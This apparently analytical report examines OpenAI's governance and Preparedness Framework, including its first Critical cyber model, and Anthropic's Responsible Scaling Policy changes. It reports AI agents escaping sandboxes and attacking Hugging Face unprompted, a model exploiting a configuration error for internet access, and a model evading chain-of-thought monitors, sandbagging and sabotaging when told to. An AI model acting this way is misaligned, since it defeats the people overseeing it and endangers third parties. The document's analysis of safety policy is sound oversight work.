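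Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified on May 12 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, Kolter added that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit still has some control over releases. Kolter was under oath, and even the critics count his testimony as proof that OpenAI has complied with that part of the agreement. It also counts against the strongest version of Lévesque's claim, since a company that always put financial interests first would not have let a committee hold up its products. But nobody has said which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. The committee had similar powers before the recapitalization, so the two requests may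 date from then. The SSC also only "requested" the delays, although it can order a halt. A week's delay that OpenAI accepted without argument would show only that the process works when a delay does the company little harm. The SSC is not publicly known to have had to stop a release that OpenAI badly wanted.

When lawyers asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The researchers do work for the corporation, but his answer leaves out the committee that is also responsible for safety and is supposed to overrule the corporation.

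### Two boards with mostly the same members

When OpenAI completed the recapitalization, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The others had to oversee themselves, because the foundation appoints and removes the corporation's directors. Training may remind them which duty applies in which meeting, but it cannot give the foundation a view independent of the corporation's board.

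Critics also doubted that the directors were independent of OpenAI's business. The agreement requires a majority of the corporation's board to be independent, but lets that board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argued that four of the board's eight members at the time were plausibly not independent, which would have left no independent majority. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website.

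On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board but not to the corporation's. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. With his appointment, two of the foundation's eleven directors sat only on its board. These two can raise objections and ask for information, but they cannot win a vote without support from directors who also sit on the corporation's board. The appointment was still more than a formality, because OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone who knew nothing about AI risk.

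*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the agreement's first anniversary, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It noted that the appointment came about a month after headlines about the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and called the appointment closer to public relations than to proactive governance. It also used documents from the Musk trial to describe OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its leaders have stakes. For instance, about two months after signing the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. Such stakes matter because the structure relies on the same few people to put the mission ahead of money, though they do not show that OpenAI got a bad deal.

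Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, published before Christiano's appointment, assessed OpenAI on 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight, largely because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: considering only the mission on safety issues, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having an independent majority. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The critics could confirm few of the commitments partly because OpenAI publishes little about them.

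The complaint about resources is the most serious, because the SSC's wide discretion is of little use without information. Its members are part-time directors. The review found no public evidence that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the corporation, although it had hired people to make grants. The foundation also had no chief executive. A committee in that position depends on the corporation's staff to tell it when something has gone wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the staff told the SSC about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

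OpenAI does not appear to have answered the grades directly. It has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack, and it describes the nonprofit as having always governed and controlled the for-profit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack in November 2026, named the nonprofit foundation as a defendant alongside the corporation.

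### The mission statement and the missing report

The Report Card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, which overstates a real change. The mission statement in OpenAI's annual nonprofit tax return no longer contained the word "safely" in the return for 2024, released in November 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026) compared the returns year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI had deleted almost all of the earlier text, leaving one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

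The Charter has described the mission in nearly the same words since 2018. The legally important version is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the California agreement kept that version in force and required the corporation to adopt the same mission. Deleting "safely" from the tax return therefore removed a public statement that safety was part of the goal, but did not change what the directors must do. OpenAI released the return just after it had promised two states to put safety first.

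AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for its planned sale of shares to the public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's power to appoint directors and the SSC's contract with the corporation would remain in place after the sale.

The agreement requires a public report on progress toward the mission "at least annually". That report would be the natural place to disclose when the SSC used its powers, what staff it has and whether anyone told it about the agents' behavior before the attack. The corporation had not published one by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a month after the recapitalization's first anniversary. The agreement sets no exact date, so OpenAI could say that the report is not yet late. It also says little about the contents, beyond requiring the report to demonstrate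 progress. OpenAI could meet that requirement with a list of products and grants, and leave out the information about the SSC.

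## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its first critical model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025, sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it must do when it finds them. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model the framework's highest rating, Critical, for the first time. The 2025 version did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, but it required OpenAI to stop developing one until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

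### How the framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to harm on that scale: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

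Each has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that use them. Security specialists call such flaws zero-days.
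- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests on a model, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can follow up with slower studies, for example by trying to get the model to do the dangerous thing. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from across the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, reviews a second report on the planned safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection.

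The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and can act without them, since the Preparedness Framework states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it, because someone could steal it or the model could do damage from inside the company.

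### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The first version, by OpenAI (2023), was stricter in some ways and less clear in others:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
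| Releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring the risk down to Medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the risk down to High; safety work may continue | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available |
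| Regular reports | Monthly, from the Preparedness team to the SAG, leadership and board | For each model the framework covers, to the SAG |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | Given lower priority |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may loosen its own requirements, on conditions |

The 2025 version fixed a mistake in how OpenAI planned to measure the risk that remains after safeguards. The 2023 plan was to run the same capability tests again with the safeguards switched on. A model that refused a plainly worded request would pass, even if users could get the answer by rephrasing it (a jailbreak). The new version instead calls for evidence on each safeguard, such as how long skilled attackers take to defeat it. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise severe, welcomed this change.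 It also approved of the new attention to misalignment during use inside the company, meaning the risk that a model does harm without any human telling it to.

Its main complaint was that OpenAI never defined "sufficiently". Without a definition, whoever applies the standard must make the difficult judgment of which safeguards are sufficient. The review also said that OpenAI had ignored its 2023 promise of independent audits, and called the weaker 2025 wording more honest. Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described the removal of the Low and Medium levels as a loss because they had made it easier to think about what different models could do. OpenAI had dropped them because they played no practical part in its preparedness work.

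The clause about rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

This floor is relative, so if the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI has to do only slightly better. But a company bound by this clause cannot become the least careful developer, so two such companies could not keep driving each other's standards down. OpenAI must also announce any change, which saves outsiders from having to work out for themselves that the standard has dropped. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the section good for these reasons but doubted that OpenAI would comply.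 OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its blog posts about its first Critical model.

OpenAI also changed the Critical cyber threshold. In 2023 the first condition required zero-day attacks "across all software projects", which no test could establish. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to meet, so the obligation takes effect sooner. In April 2025 the reviewer still thought the threshold sounded "extremely high", but a model met it less than 17 months later.

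For all three tracked risks, the Critical entry required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. This postpones a decision, as the Charter's "case-by-case agreements" do, but it has a major advantage. If OpenAI never specifies the safeguards, the default is a halt, so the delay hurts the company rather than the public. But OpenAI also decides when the specification is good enough for work to resume.

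### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It first treated a model as High in February 2026. The framework requires a review only once a year, and OpenAI's models reached the next threshold in much less time than that.

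| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| After the incident | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model |
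| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models again |

The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test of cyberattack skills, for which OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI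 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Astra was not involved, and the finding about it came separately, from tests in the first days of August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before publication. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

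The training halts applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. Models practice writing and running code at this stage, so it carries some of the same risks as release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause for models the company intended to deploy, while it tightened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were also still waiting for systems that met the new requirements.

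The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces in one step. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

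OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

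These results are impressive, but they cover only a few systems, and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI chose the stricter rating, although it could probably have argued for High and released Astra with fewer restrictions.

### Did the policy slow OpenAI down?

OpenAI slowed its training while rivals were releasing strong models. It wrote on August 18 that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman called it "a good time to slow down", and Mia Glaese, who leads safety work, said the company was very far from having everything back to normal, according to The Next Web. OpenAI estimates that its ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. After releasing Astra, it initially limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful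 cyber tools* (2026) noted that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by businesses and public agencies.

OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability, more than three weeks before concluding that it did. This was in line with the framework, which requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical. A company trying to avoid the restrictions could have kept testing until the model was ready for sale.

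It is harder to determine how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI links the two-week training halt to the Hugging Face incident, and it would presumably have had to repair its research systems after a break-in even without a policy on dangerous capabilities. The restrictions on Astra from August 7 are more clearly due to the framework. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI slowed down but cannot tell how much it gave up, because OpenAI has not separated the effects of the halt and the restrictions, put a figure on either, or said how long it held back the large run.

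The competing interpretation is that OpenAI improvised the safeguards once it needed them. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but did not publish an update in time. On August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. Two weeks later, it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days after that. OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and announced the result within a month. Its blog posts do not mention what the SAG recommended or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision.

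Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. The 2025 text required it to "halt further development" until it had specified Critical safeguards, but some work on Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that the halt applies only once a model has reached the threshold, and that it had specified the safeguards by September 1. That reading is consistent with the text, but it means OpenAI went through its first Critical designation without ever being required to stop completely.

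Many of the controls OpenAI introduced in August were already in the framework's appendix as examples for High models, including isolated test environments, limits on internet access, encryption and a second AI that monitors an agent's actions. OpenAI knew which tools it would need but had not applied them throughout its research systems, where in July it was running models that could get out. For some of the other safeguards, OpenAI could fairly say that nobody could have written good ones in 2025, before the model existed.

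Events after the release support both interpretations. On September 20, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. The isolation had a gap, as one might expect of defenses built in a few weeks. But the monitoring caught the model, and OpenAI paused this work for 11 days even though no disaster had occurred. OpenAI also said publicly that it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not yet met its own safety standards for them.

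### How good the safeguards are

OpenAI has to guard against both criminals using a Critical cyber model and the model acting on its own. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusals alone are not enough. OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect and block misuse.

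To assess the other danger, OpenAI built a test modeled on the July incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the earlier evaluation and left security weaknesses in the surrounding systems, to see whether the models would attack those systems to get the answer. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

This is encouraging, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 to OpenAI's plan to rely on behavioral tests, which cannot rule out a model that misbehaves rarely and waits for a real opportunity. OpenAI partly conceded this six days after releasing the model, when it added to its technical report on the model's safety, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that finding no failures in testing does not establish reliability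 elsewhere.

Monitoring, OpenAI's main check on a Critical model, has a similar weakness. It became less reliable with Astra, the same release that made it necessary. Much of the monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Overall, however, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules.

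### The rewritten framework has not appeared

OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the framework so that it would cover training as well as deployment and better reflect future models' capabilities, and it intended to involve outside organizations. As recently as May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

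As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework. The closest document is *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, which describes safeguards during research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes's summary, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out so that OpenAI can find weaknesses first. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room fails.

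These are more specific than anything in the 2025 framework, and some would make good rules. So far, though, they only describe what OpenAI does. The company has not said which of them it would have to keep if they became expensive, or what a model would have to do before more were required.

The missing text also matters for the other two tracked risks. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in both biology and self-improvement, according to EconoTimes. In those last two areas the model is one level below Critical, for which the published framework still has only the instruction to halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI has, for several months running, cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Risks could then emerge faster than OpenAI can find them, and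 safeguards against stolen or misused hacking tools would not solve that problem.

### The teams that were supposed to prepare

OpenAI also set up teams to prepare for very powerful models, and later broke most of them up. The best known was Superalignment, which it announced in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

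That deadline, July 2027, did not assume that AGI was distant. But OpenAI had pledged a fixed amount, a fifth of its 2023 computing power. If its computing power tripled each year, that amount would be about 2 percent of the total two years later. The cost of monitoring grows with the amount of work OpenAI monitors, so it is a better model for a lasting commitment than the pledge.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that the team never received the share of computing power it had been promised. The 2023 framework had named Superalignment as one of the groups that would recommend safeguards, so the framework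 lost one of those groups within half a year.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, disbanded in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready. He did not present this as a criticism of OpenAI in particular. The company said it supported his wish to do policy research outside the industry, and his colleagues moved to other teams.

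OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's mission internally and externally. It disbanded the team in February 2026, moved its handful of members to other work and made Achiam its chief futurist. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganization in a fast-moving company.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that it did so in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI responded that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The Next Web nevertheless reported the dissolution as fact the following day, and wrote that OpenAI had described the move as streamlining before a possible IPO.

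OpenAI still had people who could test Astra and were willing to recommend an inconvenient rating, so the Preparedness team's work could continue even if the team was disbanded. A separate team is useful mainly because it has a leader who can complain, a budget that others can check and a duty to report. The 2023 framework required the Preparedness team to report to the board every month and let it ask the SAG for an urgent review. The 2025 version dropped these provisions and does not mention the team by name, so if OpenAI did disband it, the company broke no written promise.

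### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to EconoTimes, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the case concerned at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents escaped their testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards and impose civil penalties. It claims that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court, and the 80 incidents may include minor escapes as well as serious ones.

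The framework could help the state show that the attack was foreseeable. In April 2025, 15 months before the attack, OpenAI wrote that models able to get past its sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. The framework also required safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, although OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a test is not large-scale internal use.

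OpenAI's best defense is that it misjudged one model's abilities and then responded quickly. OpenAI says its retrospective tests showed that the safeguards it already used for its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate protection when it ran the July test but did not use it.

The framework leaves enforcement to OpenAI's own executives and directors, who can also rewrite it. If California wins the order it wants, OpenAI would need a judge's permission to loosen any safeguard in the order, even if a rival had released a more dangerous model without safeguards.

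## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023, three months before OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. Both companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to match those capabilities with safeguards. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, so it would have to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It left this promise in the policy through three revisions and withdrew it in February 2026. In November 2026, it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

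### The 2023 policy

The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's existing models needed only ASL-2. A model that could help people create biological weapons, for instance, would need ASL-3, with stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

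Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had been hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. The company did set a deadline for part of the work, promising to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The ASL-4 tests were therefore due by the time it had an ASL-3 model. This was better than a calendar date because faster progress would bring the deadline forward.

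Anthropic also expected that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, such as reliably preventing misuse by foreign states. It hoped that by the time these were needed, governments would see the danger and coordinate with it. The RSP therefore allowed for fast progress in AI, but its higher levels relied on governments acting just as fast.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

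Version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but gave Anthropic more discretion over when it applied. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company replaced tests specified in advance with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would also no longer automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. It would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it first chose, did not justify ASL-3.

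Some of the changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had not followed exactly. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests with the safety margin it had promised. Under that margin, a test should give a warning while models would still need a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it could not measure the margin with confidence.

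Such a margin also gives less warning when progress speeds up. Anthropic measures scale by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a sixfold margin gives about ten months' warning. If the pace of progress doubles, the same margin gives about five.

Version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped the deadline for defining tests for the next level. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

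Within two months, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. Under the old deadline, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by then. The new thresholds partly met that requirement by describing capabilities that would require stronger protection, but the safeguards for ASL-4 remained largely undefined.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated ASL-3. From May 14, 2025, the standard no longer required protecting a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic made it when the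 standard was about to take effect, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

Anthropic was better prepared for ASL-3 itself. It had published its plans in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. They had four layers:

- limits on who could use a model with reduced safeguards
- classifiers, which are AI models that read prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones
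- slower and more thorough monitoring of completed answers
- a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks

Anthropic says it has applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It found the ASL-3 standard feasible at a reasonable cost, and says the RSP led it to build better classifiers. Anthropic applied the rule as written and never had to pause for lack of ASL-3, because it had the safeguards in place when it needed them. The threat of a pause was presumably one reason they were ready.

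### What changed in version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, the lower of its two for AI research. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to make a case that it had identified and dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10 the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

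Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and dropped the entry-level threshold. It still covers the underlying risk, under the heading of "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and Anthropic had already promised to write reports on sabotage for its strongest models. The larger change was to the pause:

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
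| Safeguards for more capable models | Safety levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, recommended to the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Non-binding descriptions of planned ASL-3 measures | A published roadmap of goals that Anthropic grades but does not have to meet |
| Regular reporting | From 2024, reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
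| Outside review | From 2024, some input from external experts | Public review of a Risk Report, if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions |

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For AI that dramatically accelerates research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the model acting on its own.

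Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold consist mostly of activities. It will run ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, test its models for harmful tendencies, and publish its findings. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

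The roadmap is meant to keep up the pressure that the threat of a pause once provided. Anthropic promises to try not to lower goals simply because it missed them. Some goals were easy, such as one completed by April 2 that only required Anthropic to launch its security research projects. A harder goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This was real progress, but if Anthropic had failed, the RSP would have required only an explanation.

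Risk Reports must describe how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what protects against those dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks.

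Outside reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their assessment, including whether Anthropic redacted anything important to their disagreements with it. This is one of the strongest parts of version 3.0, because an outsider can contradict the company publicly after seeing its evidence. But Anthropic does not have to change anything after a bad review.

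### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic said it replaced the promise because the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards at higher levels.

The ambiguity is clearest in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is clearly low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were unclear, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the end.

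A company that has doubts can err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, so ambiguity alone does not justify giving up a pause. Anthropic argued that its doubts made it hard to persuade others. It had hoped to announce that a model had crossed a dangerous line and use the evidence to convince rivals and governments to act, but an announcement that a model *might* have crossed the line is much less persuasive.

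Anthropic could claim some success on regulation, since California, New York and the European Union had begun requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But the US federal government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and no law was going to make Anthropic's rivals pause if Anthropic did.

Anthropic illustrated how difficult the higher levels could be by citing the research institute RAND, which considers its SL5 security standard "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organizations. This example is weaker than it looks, because version 3.0 recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower, even for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy.

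Anthropic's argument rests mainly on competition. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. This might well be true, particularly if the pause were long and the company were not far ahead. However, every developer that considers itself more careful than its worst competitor could make the same argument, and that is probably most of them. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before a rival had forced it to choose whether to pause, acknowledging that the situation had "not yet arisen".

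OpenAI handled the same worry in its 2025 framework with a narrow exception that applies if a rival has already released a dangerous system. Anthropic could have kept its promise and added a similar exception.

People who relied on the promise can fairly object that Anthropic had presented it as binding. The company's summary of the 2024 revision described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic had hoped the RSP would force it to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. An employee or official who read those words had good reason to expect a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

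Anthropic responds that it always intended the RSP to be a "living document". It did reserve the right to make changes, and it published this one with its reasons. OpenAI, by contrast, has left its promise to help a rival on its website without explaining whether it still applies. Still, readers of a living document would expect the company to update its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not necessarily to remove the rule that made those safeguards compulsory.

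### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for accelerating AI research. One applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a three-month lead allows a delay of at most about three months.

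The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.

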